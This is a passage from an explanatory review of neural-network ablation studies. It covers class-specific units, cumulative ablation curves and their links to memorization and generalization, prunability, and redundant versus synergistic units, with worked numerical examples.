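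Gains of this sort are also not self-repair, in which later components partly make up for the removed unit. Lowering one class's score can help other classes without any such response. Suppose a picture of a living room scores 5.0 for bedroom and 4.8 for living room, so the network misclassifies it. If the bed unit contributes 0.5 to the bedroom score, removing it lowers that score to 4.5, and the network classifies the picture correctly. Accuracy on living rooms has gone up, but nothing has restored the network's ability to recognize bedrooms. Self-repair would have pushed the bedroom score partway back up. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Kanda and colleagues measured how later components responded, so their results can't show whether that happened.

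### Units that matter to many classes, to one, or to none

In a very small network, the effects of single units are large enough to see without taking a maximum. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network on MNIST with only 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. It classified 94.6 percent of the test digits correctly. They then removed the first-layer units one by one:

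| Unit removed | Overall accuracy drop (points) | Effect on single digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Over 80 points lost on each of 1, 4, 7 and 9, and around 30 on 6 and 8 |
| 3 | 25.4 | A gain of 5.7 points on 5 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Damage almost entirely to 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Unit 12 is important to much of the task, unit 19 mainly to one digit, and unit 6 to hardly anything. An overall measure would rank unit 19 well below unit 12, as the averaging argument predicts, but with only ten classes, losing one digit still lowers the overall score by more than 11 points. Removing any of three other units had as little effect as removing unit 6. The incoming weights of all four units had barely changed from their random starting values, so these units had probably learned almost nothing. In 20 other networks, removing a unit tended to do more damage if its weights had changed more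 during training.

Drops of this size are unusual, probably because 20 units leave little room for redundancy. The network shows that the three kinds of unit can coexist, but not how common each is in a network with hundreds of units per layer. It also doesn't address the disagreement between Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, because "class-specific" here describes the damage from removing a unit, and such a unit need not have a high class selectivity index.

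Some of the same researchers took up that question a year later. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, gave each unit a second score with the same form as the selectivity index but with accuracy changes in place of activations:

$$\text{ablation effect selectivity} = \frac{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\text{rest}}}{\Delta_{\max} + \Delta_{\text{rest}}}$$

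Here Δ_max is the largest change in accuracy on any class after removing the unit, and Δ_rest is the average change on the other classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 8 points on one class and by an average of 0.5 points on the others, the unit scores 7.5/8.5, or 0.88. They computed both scores for networks with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters and small pictures of clothing.

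The two scores picked out different units. On a map that placed units with similar activity near each other, the units most selective for a class by activation formed different clusters from those whose removal affected that class most selectively. Meyes and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures what a unit does. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' success in predicting the worst-hit class from activations, but the removal score is a ratio, so a unit gets a perfect 1 even if removing it causes only one additional error in one class and none elsewhere. In a network that often stays fairly accurate after losing half the units in a layer, many single-unit removals will change the classification of only a few pictures, and the score will then be mostly noise. Meyes and colleagues also compared the clusters by eye and did not report a correlation between the two scores.

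### Evidence from sound and from faces

A study of an audio network suggests that class-specific effects also occur outside image classifiers, though it removed small groups of units rather than single ones. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) examined a transformer with 36,864 neurons in 12 layers, trained to fill in hidden parts of unlabeled recordings. They called a neuron class-specific if it was active for few classes but often for the class in question, and they trained a simple classifier on the network's output for each task.

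On a set of acted speech recordings, zeroing the 22 neurons specific to both anger and happiness lowered accuracy on those two emotions and changed accuracy on the others little. Zeroing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. On a set of music clips, the reported effect of zeroing 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz was an improvement on country and pop. Zeroing 26 random neurons changed nothing. The music result shows that the chosen neurons affect the classifier's output, perhaps by drawing country and pop clips toward the wrong genre, but it isn't evidence that the network needs them to recognize classical music or jazz.

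The speech result is closer to the result for the bed unit, but the random neurons are a weak comparison. Kawamura and colleagues chose the class-specific neurons partly because they were often active, and random neurons are probably active less often. Removing more active neurons could do more damage regardless of what they respond to.

Comparing the effect with that of suppressing units selective for something else deals better with that problem. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a network whose units are arranged on a sheet so that those with similar preferences lie close together. Suppressing the top 10 percent of face-selective units in its image-processing part impaired face recognition, while suppressing the regions selective for bodies, scenes or objects left it almost intact.

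## Removing random sets of units: links to memorization and generalization

Removing a single unit usually changes performance very little. Morcos and colleagues also removed increasingly large random sets of units. How fast accuracy falls as more units are removed is one measure of a network's *reliance on single directions*. Networks that had memorized their training labels relied on single directions more than networks that generalized.

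A network generalizes if it does about as well on new pictures as on the ones it trained on. The *generalization gap* is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a network with 100 percent training accuracy and 80 percent test accuracy has a gap of 20 percentage points.

### Fitting random labels

Networks trained on random labels show an extreme failure to generalize. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), researchers replaced all the labels in a standard set of pictures with random ones, so one frog might be labeled "truck" and another "ship". Nothing in the pictures predicts such labels, but networks still fitted them perfectly, with the same training settings that work for true labels. In a milder version, each picture had a fixed probability of receiving a random label. As the researchers raised that probability toward 1 on CIFAR-10, the test error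 approached 90 percent, the same as guessing.

A network can do this because it has far more adjustable weights than training pictures. The 11-layer network that Morcos and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has about 7.8 million convolutional weights for 50,000 training pictures, or roughly 156 weights per picture.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is a puzzle. On the classical account, a model generalizes because it can express only simple rules, and a simple rule that fits the training pictures will probably fit others too. Such a model would fail to fit random labels even on its training pictures, but these networks fit them almost perfectly and fail only on the test pictures. The same architecture can therefore generalize or memorize depending on the labels, so limits on the rules it can express don't explain which it does. Morcos and colleagues looked inside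 the trained networks for differences between those that memorize and those that generalize.

### Why a memorizing network might be easier to damage

Their reasoning uses *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest complete description of something. Random labels have no description shorter than the full list, which takes about 166,000 bits for 50,000 labels in ten classes, at 3.32 bits per label. True labels mostly follow a pattern, so a description of the pattern can replace most of the list. A network that memorizes should therefore need a longer description than one that has learned the pattern.

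Morcos and colleagues infer that the memorizing network uses more of its capacity, and so more of its directions. A random disturbance is then more likely to affect a direction that matters. For example, if a network uses 80 of its 100 units, removing one at random has an 80 percent chance of removing a unit in use, compared with 20 percent if the network uses only 20.

They assume, in a footnote, that the memorizing network uses a non-negligible fraction of its capacity. This isn't guaranteed. Stored as 32-bit numbers, 7.8 million weights take up about 1,500 times as many bits as the random labels. Training almost certainly stores labels much less efficiently than that, but a large enough network could in principle keep them all in a small fraction of its units, which random removals would seldom hit.

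The argument also assumes that a network with a longer description uses more units, which may not hold when units duplicate each other. A duplicate adds almost nothing to the description, so a network with a short description might still use every unit it has. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) reports something close to this. In wide networks, a random group of neurons from the last hidden layer could predict the whole network's output, with an error that halved each time the group size quadrupled. The researchers call such groups clones. Clones appeared when the network fitted its training set with zero error and the training included weight decay, which keeps weights small. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes the same phenomenon and attributes the better accuracy of wider networks to averaging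 over more clones.

A network like this should survive the loss of many last-layer units because the remaining ones perform the same function. On the description-length argument, it would survive because the lost units were unused. Both accounts predict that networks which generalize are hard to damage, so this robustness doesn't show that they use few directions.

Memorizing and finding structure are also less distinct in practice than in the argument. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on new images. The first stage could speed up or improve the second, but sometimes hindered it because the later layers had specialized. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) similarly concludes that networks trained on noisy labels retain an ability to generalize to the true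 ones.

### The cumulative ablation curve

To test the idea, Morcos and colleagues used a procedure with four steps:

1. Measure the accuracy of the intact network.
2. Put the units in a random order, set the first one to zero and measure accuracy again.
3. Set the next unit to zero as well, keep the earlier ones at zero, and measure again. Continue until every unit in the chosen layers is at zero.
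4. Repeat with new random orders and average the results. Morcos and colleagues used ten orders, since any one order might happen to begin with the units that matter most.

The network gets no further training along the way. Plotting accuracy against the number of units removed gives the *cumulative ablation curve*, which starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance. The area under the curve condenses it into one number. If there are *N* units and *A*ₖ is the accuracy after *k* removals, the area as a share of the largest possible one is

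$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{A_{k-1}+A_k}{2}$$

Suppose two networks have four units each. As its units are removed one by one, the first network's accuracy falls from 1.0 to 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the area under its accuracy curve is 0.59. The second network's accuracy goes from 1.0 to 1.0, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.1, for an area of 0.80. The second network relies less on single directions, even though both start and finish at the same accuracy.

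### Networks trained on corrupted labels

Morcos and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after shuffling a chosen fraction of the labels, which breaks the link between those labels and the pictures but keeps the number of pictures in each class the same. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 512 units, and the researchers removed units from both. In the two convolutional networks, they removed feature maps only from the last three layers. In the CIFAR-10 network, those layers contain 1,536 of the 2,816 feature maps.

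They measured training accuracy throughout, because a network trained on random labels does no better than chance on test data, even with all its units intact. All the networks started at about 100 percent. For ImageNet, a picture counted as correctly classified if the right class was among the five with the highest scores.

On all three datasets, the networks trained on corrupted labels lost accuracy faster than those trained on true labels, though a network with more corrupted labels did not always lose accuracy faster than one with fewer. Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to the units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and this too hurt the memorizing networks more.

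These curves average over all the training pictures, so they don't show whether a network trained on partly corrupted labels loses the wrong labels before the right ones. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, compared mislabeled and correctly labeled pictures within one network, a 9-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of its labels wrong. For a given picture, they searched for the feature map (or, in a fully connected layer, the single weight) that mattered most to the network's answer on that picture and least to its answers on others. They zeroed it and repeated the search until the answer changed. This took 5.1 removals on average for a mislabeled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. The removals for mislabeled pictures also did less damage to the network's answers on the rest of the training set.

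This search was targeted, so it doesn't show how many random removals it would take to have the same effect. But it suggests a mechanism that the description-length argument leaves out. A memorized label may be easy to lose because it depends on only a few units, however much of the network's capacity the memorized labels use in total.

Maini and colleagues' findings also bear on the choice to remove feature maps only from the last three layers. Several researchers had located memorization in a network's final layers. If they were right, removing feature maps only there would exaggerate how fragile a memorizing network is as a whole. Maini and colleagues instead found the critical feature maps scattered over many layers, with a similar spread for mislabeled and correctly labeled pictures. When they reset the final layers to an earlier stage of training, the network still gave most mislabeled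 pictures their wrong labels. So the restriction probably did not produce the 2018 result, though the experiment doesn't show how losing early feature maps would have affected those networks.

The use of training accuracy matters more for interpretation. Maini and colleagues trained another network so that each training picture had a few units of its own, active only for that picture, alongside units that were active for all. The aim was to steer memorization into the picture-specific units. They then removed all of those units:

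| Pictures (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Training, correct labels | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Training, wrong labels | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| Test | 79.3% | 82.7% |

Accuracy on the whole training set fell by about 18 points, but the network got better at classifying new pictures. Most of the correctly labeled pictures that it stopped classifying correctly were ambiguous or unusual, and it had probably memorized those too. A steep fall in training accuracy on a cumulative ablation curve can therefore look like serious damage when the network is losing what it memorized and keeping what it can use on new pictures.

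### 200 networks trained on the same pictures

Corrupted labels force a network to memorize, so Morcos and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks differ in the same way. They trained 200 networks with the same architecture on unmodified CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the training pictures and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. They varied the learning rate to get some networks that generalized well and others that generalized badly.

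The five networks that generalized best withstood random removals better than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200 networks, those with a larger area under the curve tended to have a lower generalization error. However, the points fell into separate clusters rather than a smooth band, as if networks switched abruptly from one degree of reliance to another. Morcos and colleagues suggested that training might settle into a few distinct kinds of solution. They also noted a negative correlation between area and error within the clusters, giving one cluster as an example.

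A follow-up, *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018), compared the eighth layers of every pair of the 200 networks. Its method finds weighted combinations of units in one network that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in the other, so it can detect that two layers carry the same information even when no single units match. The networks fell into five groups that corresponded to their learning rates and matched the ablation clusters almost perfectly, although the method involves no ablation. It remained unclear how else the five kinds of solution differ.

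The comparison of the best five networks with the worst five may thus be largely a comparison of learning rates. If one learning rate produces networks that both generalize well and withstand removals, the two properties will be correlated across the 200 networks even if neither affects the other. The correlation within the clusters is better evidence for a closer link, because the learning rate hardly varies there, but Morcos and colleagues do not quantify it.

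Newer work makes a shared effect of the learning rate more plausible. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that a large learning rate makes networks both less dependent on spurious correlations and easier to prune. A spurious correlation is a cue that works only on the training pictures, such as grass behind every cow. The paper measures compressibility as the share of test accuracy a network keeps after losing some of its neurons or filters, which is close to what an ablation curve measures.

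### Choosing a model without test pictures

If a network's reliance on single directions is correlated with how well it generalizes, researchers could use that reliance to choose between networks without setting test images aside. Morcos and colleagues tried this in two ways.

They followed the area under the ablation curve while one network trained. The area began to fall when the training and test losses began to diverge, which is when a network starts to overfit and when one would want to stop training. The rank correlation between area and test loss during training was −0.728. They attribute this figure to a fully connected network trained on MNIST in the text, but to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 in the plot's caption.

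Whichever network was used, the correlation comes from repeated measurements of a single training run. Two quantities that both drift during training will correlate even if they are unrelated. The matching turning points are more persuasive than the correlation, but they are still only one example.

For the other test, they trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of pictures the network processes before each change to its weights). The rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area:

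| Where the chosen setting ranked among the 48 | Choosing by area | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 13% | 2% |
| In the top 5 | 83% | 10% |
| In the top 10 | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was within about 1 percent of the best available. So the method nearly always finds a good setting, though rarely the best one. Morcos and colleagues cautioned that the method might not carry over to more complicated datasets.

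Part of the 0.914 may reflect how well the networks fit their training pictures. An ablation curve starts at the intact network's accuracy, so a network that fits its training pictures poorly will have both a small area under the curve and poor test accuracy. To learn anything about single directions, one has to compare networks that fit their training pictures about equally well, or correct the area for the curve's starting height.

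### Pruning as a later test

In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) tested a closely related idea on 324 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They removed single weights instead of whole units, usually starting with the smallest, and defined a network's *prunability* as the smallest fraction of its weights it can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10 percent. For example, a network with a training loss of 0.010 that can lose up to 70 percent of its weights before the loss passes 0.011 has a prunability of 0.3. A lower value means the network is easier to prune.

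Networks that needed a smaller fraction of their weights tended to have smaller generalization gaps. Kuhn and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every pair of networks and subtracts the share that two measures put in opposite orders from the share that they put in the same order. The value was 0.65, so prunability put about 82 percent of pairs in the right order. Removing weights at random, which is closer to the 2018 procedure, gave 0.58. When Kuhn and colleagues varied one training setting at a time, most of the relationship disappeared:

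| What differed between the networks | Smallest weights first | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| All settings | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Dropout rate only | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth only | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Width only | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Data augmentation only | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Weight decay only | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The exception is dropout, a training method that switches off random units at every step. It is meant to improve generalization, and it also directly trains a network to work with units missing. One would therefore expect prunability and generalization to correlate strongly across networks trained with different amounts of dropout, but that correlation would be weak evidence about networks that differ in other ways.

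Kuhn and colleagues also tested a harder case, *double descent*, where the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as networks get wider. A measure that only grows or only shrinks with width can't follow such a curve. Prunability followed it to some extent. Its rank correlation with test loss was 0.36, better than the other measures they tried. Its correlation with test error, the share of pictures misclassified, was only 0.13.

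How much of a network can be removed without hurting its performance also depends on its task. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) reports that most small networks trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 lost 99 percent of their weights with no discernible drop in performance. Performance dropped slightly in networks trained on 4 and 9, which are harder to tell apart. Comparing ablation curves from networks trained on different tasks is therefore a poor way to judge which network generalizes better.

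### Damage during training

*The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019) seems to find the opposite. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues removed filters from networks several times during training and recorded how much test accuracy fell each time. They defined *instability* as the fraction of accuracy lost, so a drop from 80 to 60 percent is an instability of 0.25. On CIFAR-10, the pruning methods that caused larger immediate drops produced networks with higher final test accuracy. The correlation between stability and final accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, and −0.43 for ResNet18. Removing the largest filters reduced accuracy more at the time than removing the smallest, but could lead to higher final accuracy.

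This result does not contradict the 2018 one, because these networks kept training after each removal, whereas a cumulative ablation curve describes a finished network with no chance to recover. Bartoldson and colleagues compare their removals to noise, which researchers often add during training to improve generalization. In support of this, they found that zeroing filters for 50 training steps and then letting them back in gave much the same benefit as removing them permanently. But when a pruning method was already very disruptive, making it more so lowered the final accuracy.

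They also tested how sensitive the trained networks were to small changes in their weights. Networks that underwent more damaging removals during training were less sensitive, and the less sensitive networks generalized better. This fits the 2018 finding that trained networks that tolerate disturbance better tend to generalize better. Disturbing a network during training is one way to make it more tolerant.

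### Correlation and cause

The corrupted-label experiments support the causal claim that training a network on random labels makes it rely more on single directions, because Morcos and colleagues changed only the labels. The experiments don't show that this reliance makes a network generalize badly, since the random labels alone guarantee poor test accuracy, however the network stores them.

The evidence is weaker for networks trained on true labels. Kuhn and colleagues compared pairs of networks to measure how much prunability helps predict which one has the larger generalization gap when the training settings are already known. A higher score makes a direct causal link more plausible. Prunability scored 0.032 and the random version scored 0.038. They conclude that a direct link seems "somewhat less likely".

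By the same test, a network's *margins* scored 0.176. A margin is the distance between a picture and the point where the network would change its answer. Margins also predicted the generalization gap better than prunability did, with a rank correlation of 0.81. They could explain why prunability and generalization go together. If most pictures lie far from the point where the answer changes, a network can lose some units, or be given a slightly unfamiliar picture, and still answer correctly. None of these studies tested that explanation by comparing ablation curves between networks with equal margins.

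A direct test would be to lower a network's reliance on single directions, change as little else as possible, and measure whether test accuracy improves. Morcos and colleagues proposed penalizing this reliance during training, which could make such a test possible, but left it for future work.

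## Removing chosen groups of units: redundancy and joint effects

A random set of units mixes important ones with unimportant ones, so researchers choose the group deliberately when they want to find out how particular units work together. Removing a group can have a very different effect from removing its units one at a time, as two tiny classifiers illustrate.

### Duplicate units and joint units

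Both classifiers receive equal numbers of cat and dog pictures and correctly classify every picture as a cat or a dog. Each has two units, A and B, whose activations are either 0 or 1.

In the first classifier, units A and B both output 1 for every cat and 0 for every dog. The next layer adds the two outputs and labels the picture "cat" if the sum is above 0.5. Zeroing either unit alone lowers the sum for cats from 2 to 1, which is still above 0.5, so the label stays the same. Zeroing both makes the classifier label every picture "dog", and accuracy falls to 50 percent, the same as guessing.

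In the second classifier, exactly one of units A and B is active for a cat, and both or neither are active for a dog. The four combinations are equally common, and the next layer outputs "cat" when A and B differ. Unit A is active for half the cats and half the dogs, so its class selectivity index and its mutual information with the class are both 0. But zeroing A produces a wrong answer on every picture where A was active, so accuracy falls to 50 percent. It stays at 50 percent if B is zeroed too.

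Liu, Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, give both arrangements as examples of why scores for individual units are not enough. A simple way to measure the difference is the *interaction*, the damage from removing both units minus the sum of the separate damages:

$$\text{interaction} = D_{AB} - (D_A + D_B)$$

| Accuracy drop (points) | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
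|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate units | 0 | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Joint units | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |

Removing one unit at a time would make the duplicates look unimportant and the joint units look essential, although each classifier loses the same 50 points when the pair is removed. Trained networks also have positive interactions. Liu and colleagues report that Meyes and colleagues often found that removing a pair of units did more damage than the two single removals added together.

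Two units can show a positive interaction in accuracy without being duplicates. Suppose the bedroom score for a picture leads the next class by 1.0, and a bed unit and a lamp unit each contribute 0.6 to that lead. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 0.4, but removing both reduces it to −0.2 and makes the answer wrong. The two units detect different things, and their effects on the score add up. The interaction appears only because accuracy depends on which score is highest. A negative interaction can also be misleading, because accuracy that has already fallen to chance has little room to fall further. Measuring the interaction in the scores instead of in accuracy avoids both problems.

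### Removing units in order of information

Liu and colleagues tested whether the information in individual units predicts the damage from removing many of them. They reduced each unit's activation to one bit, which for a ReLU unit records whether it is active at all, and then scored the unit in three ways. *Entropy* is highest when the unit is active for half the pictures. The second score is mutual information with the class. The third, *Kullback-Leibler selectivity*, measures how far the unit's behavior on one class departs from its behavior overall, and takes the class with the largest departure:

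$$\max_y \sum_t P(t \mid y)\,\log_2\frac{P(t \mid y)}{P(t)}$$

Here *t* is the unit's bit and *y* is a class. With ten equally common classes, a unit active for all dogs and nothing else scores log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, while a unit active for five whole classes scores 1 bit. Mutual information ranks these two units in the opposite order. A unit inactive for only one class also scores 3.32 bits, so this measure detects a kind of unit that the class selectivity index misses.

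The first version of the study used a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. A later version added networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Liu and colleagues removed more and more units, starting with those that scored lowest or highest, and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after removing units at random.

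None of the scores was a good guide when all of a network's units were ranked together. In a network trained with dropout, accuracy fell quickly when the units with the least mutual information were removed first. Almost all of those units were in the first layer, where they detect general features that the second layer needs.

Ranking the units within each layer separately changed the result. In networks with ReLUs, removing the units with high mutual information or high Kullback-Leibler selectivity generally did more damage than removing random units, and removing those with low scores did less. One exception was the second layer of a FashionMNIST network, where removing the least selective units did more damage than random removal. The pattern was also weaker in networks with batch normalization and in networks that used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of the ReLU.

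Liu and colleagues describe the conflict with the 2018 finding as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group (here, each layer) disappears or reverses when the data are pooled. This can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues found no positive link between selectivity and damage even within single layers of their CIFAR-10 network. That network used batch normalization, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

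The method of removal probably matters too, because removing units in order of selectivity eventually takes out whole sets of duplicates. The fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network seems to contain such sets. Liu and colleagues had to remove about 250 of its highest-scoring units before the network could no longer classify, yet 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. Most of the 250 would therefore look dispensable if removed one at a time.

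Inactive units make the layer-by-layer result harder to interpret. Only about 70 units in the third hidden layer of that network appeared to be active. A unit that never responds scores zero on all three measures, and removing it changes nothing. A ranking can therefore do better than random removal just by separating active units from inactive ones, even if selective active units matter no more than unselective active ones.

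### Groups chosen for one class

Liu and colleagues also warn that if one class is very easy to recognize, every unit's highest selectivity may be for that class, and a group of top-scoring units could be useless for other classes. One solution is to choose a separate group for each class. Zhou and colleagues did this with a *greedy* search over the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places. For a given class, they removed the unit whose removal lowered accuracy the most, then repeated the search with that unit still removed, and so on.

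Removing five chosen units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average across classes, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. The intact network averaged 50.6 percent, so removing ten units left a typical class at about 10 percent or less. Removing random units had a negligible effect. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Zhou and colleagues appear to have measured the drops on the same images that guided the search, which favors the chosen units over the random ones. Still, chance alone could hardly produce a gap this large.

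Bau and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring the damage on held-out pictures. Besides the four units in VGG-16 that mattered most for ski resorts, they removed the top 20 of the layer's 512 units, and separately removed everything except those 20:

| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
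| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two columns report accuracy on different tasks. In the first, the network only has to separate ski resorts from everything else, with both groups weighted equally, so guessing gives 50 percent. An accuracy of 53.5 percent there means the network has almost lost the ability to recognize ski resorts. In the second, it has to choose among 365 classes, and guessing gives 0.27 percent, so at 52.6 percent it still handles the full task nearly as well as before.

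For the same reason, the ski-resort figures are not comparable with the class accuracies of Zhou and colleagues, which are the share of a class's pictures that the network assigns to the correct class out of 365. Suppose a network recognizes 63 percent of ski resorts and never mistakes another scene for one. Its two-way accuracy is the average of 63 and 100, or 81.5 percent. If it then recognizes only 28 percent of ski resorts, its class accuracy falls by 35 points, but its two-way accuracy falls by 17.5 points, to 64 percent.

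The result for ski resorts was typical. Across the 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered two-way accuracy to 53.0 percent on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points. Accuracy would have fallen far less if the other 492 units had held usable copies of the same information, so this layer has limited redundancy for any one class. Removing the 20 units for ski resorts must also have lowered accuracy on other classes, because all-class accuracy fell by 0.7 points and losing one class completely could lower it by at most 0.27.

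Neither method is guaranteed to find the most damaging group of a given size. Bau and colleagues ranked each unit by its effect on an otherwise intact network, so a pair of duplicates would rank near the bottom. A greedy search can detect that a unit has become important after its duplicate is gone, but nothing would lead it to remove the first duplicate, since removing that one alone appears to do no damage. Neither study calculated the interaction between units, so it isn't clear how much of the damage comes from units that substitute for one another.

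### Information that the network may not use

Researchers often look for important units with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to identify the class from a group of units' activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the class, but not that the network uses it. Hayne and colleagues compared the presence of this information with its use by also fitting a probe to each of the 16 groups of units they zeroed.

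Damage here means the number of places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes. Removing the most damaging group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered bookcases by almost 300 places. For juncos, a kind of small bird, removing a group from any layer lowered the class by at most 60 places, and the most damaging group was in the second-to-last layer. The groups that matter, and the layers they are in, therefore vary from class to class.

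Probes did well both on units that responded more to the class than to other pictures and on units that responded less to it. Zeroing the units that responded less had no effect on recognizing the class. Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes and ablation identify overlapping but different sets of units, and that a good probe score is weak evidence that a unit is important.

Redundancy could explain part of the mismatch. Hayne and colleagues zeroed one group at a time, so two groups with the same information could each look unimportant, as duplicate units do. Zeroing several of the high-scoring groups together would help distinguish information the network doesn't use from information it encodes in more than one place.

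### Measuring redundancy and joint information directly

Information theory can also distinguish duplicates from joint units without removing anything. Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, used a quantity called *O-information*. For *n* variables, here a group of units together with the class label, it is

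$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[H(Z_j) - H(Z_{-j})\right]$$

*H(Z)* is the entropy of all the variables together, *H(Zⱼ)* is the entropy of one variable, and *H(Z₋ⱼ)* is the entropy of all the others. A positive value means that the group is mainly redundant, and a negative value means that it is mainly *synergistic*, with information that is available only from the variables together.

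The two cat-and-dog classifiers each have three variables: A, B and the class. With duplicates, all three always match, so every entropy is 1 bit and Ω is 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1. With joint units, any two variables determine the third. The entropy of all three together is 2 bits, as is the entropy of any pair, so Ω is 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

Clauw and colleagues applied this to 20 small MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 units. The first layer was mainly redundant and the last mainly synergistic, whereas Liu and colleagues had suggested that deeper layers are more redundant. Clauw and colleagues think that measures based on single units can't capture how groups share information, but the size of the networks may also matter. A layer of 20 units can hold few duplicates, while the CIFAR-10 layer that could lose most of its 250 useful units was much wider. The CIFAR-10 result came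 from removing units, so it doesn't depend on any information measure.

To test whether synergistic groups are important, Clauw and colleagues reset a network to its starting weights and trained only the synergistic units. They avoided simply removing these units because the resulting unfamiliar activations could lower accuracy by themselves. The retrained networks lost less accuracy than those built from random units or from units with high mutual information. This shows that the synergistic units make a good small network when they train together, but not that the original trained network depended on them.

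### Redundancy in wide networks

If redundancy requires spare capacity, it should increase as networks get wider. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) varied the width of several image classifiers from a quarter to four times the standard size and counted two kinds of unit that a network could do without. *Prunable* units are those whose removal hardly changes the network's output. *Redundant* units are those whose activations are linear combinations of other units' activations in the same layer.

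Redundancy and prunability don't imply each other. A unit with a unique activation is prunable if the next layer gives it a weight of zero, while removing a duplicate unit can change the classifier's output. Suppose two units both output 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the next layer gives them weights of 10 and −9 when computing the cat score. The cat score for a cat is 10 − 9 = 1. Without the first unit, it becomes −9, and the classifier no longer recognizes cats. The remaining unit still carries the same information, but the next layer's weights only work when both units are present. A large drop in accuracy after an ablation therefore doesn't show that the lost information was unique.

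Casper and colleagues measured prunability by removing random units until 20 percent of the network's predictions changed. In convolutional layers they treated each position in a feature map as a separate unit, so their results don't describe the removal of whole maps. In most of the networks, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. Changing only the spread of the random starting weights could change whether a network developed more prunable units or more redundant ones.

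Both kinds also became more numerous in wider networks trained on random labels, so having many of them does not mean that a network generalizes. The clones in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, random groups of last-layer units that can each stand in for the whole layer, are a stricter kind of redundancy with a closer link to good test accuracy. To find them, the researchers kept one random group at a time, zeroed the rest of the layer and did no retraining. In networks with 512 to 1,024 units in that layer, a fairly small group could still classify almost all the training pictures correctly:

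| Training data | Units in the last hidden layer | Units needed for almost 100% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (odd or even digit) | 512 | About 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | About 100 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1,024 | About 200 |

Above these sizes, a group made about as many errors on test images as a complete network of the same width. The clones were fully formed only late in training. On CIFAR-10, the full network fitted all its training images after about 160 passes through the data, and the larger groups did so over the next 20. Test error fell slightly during those 20 passes and then stopped falling.

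Clones need weight decay to form, whereas Casper and colleagues found that weight decay made only a modest difference to their two kinds of unit. Different definitions of redundancy can explain the disagreement. Casper and colleagues call a unit redundant if other units can reproduce its activation, but the later study requires a whole random group of units to perform the layer's function.

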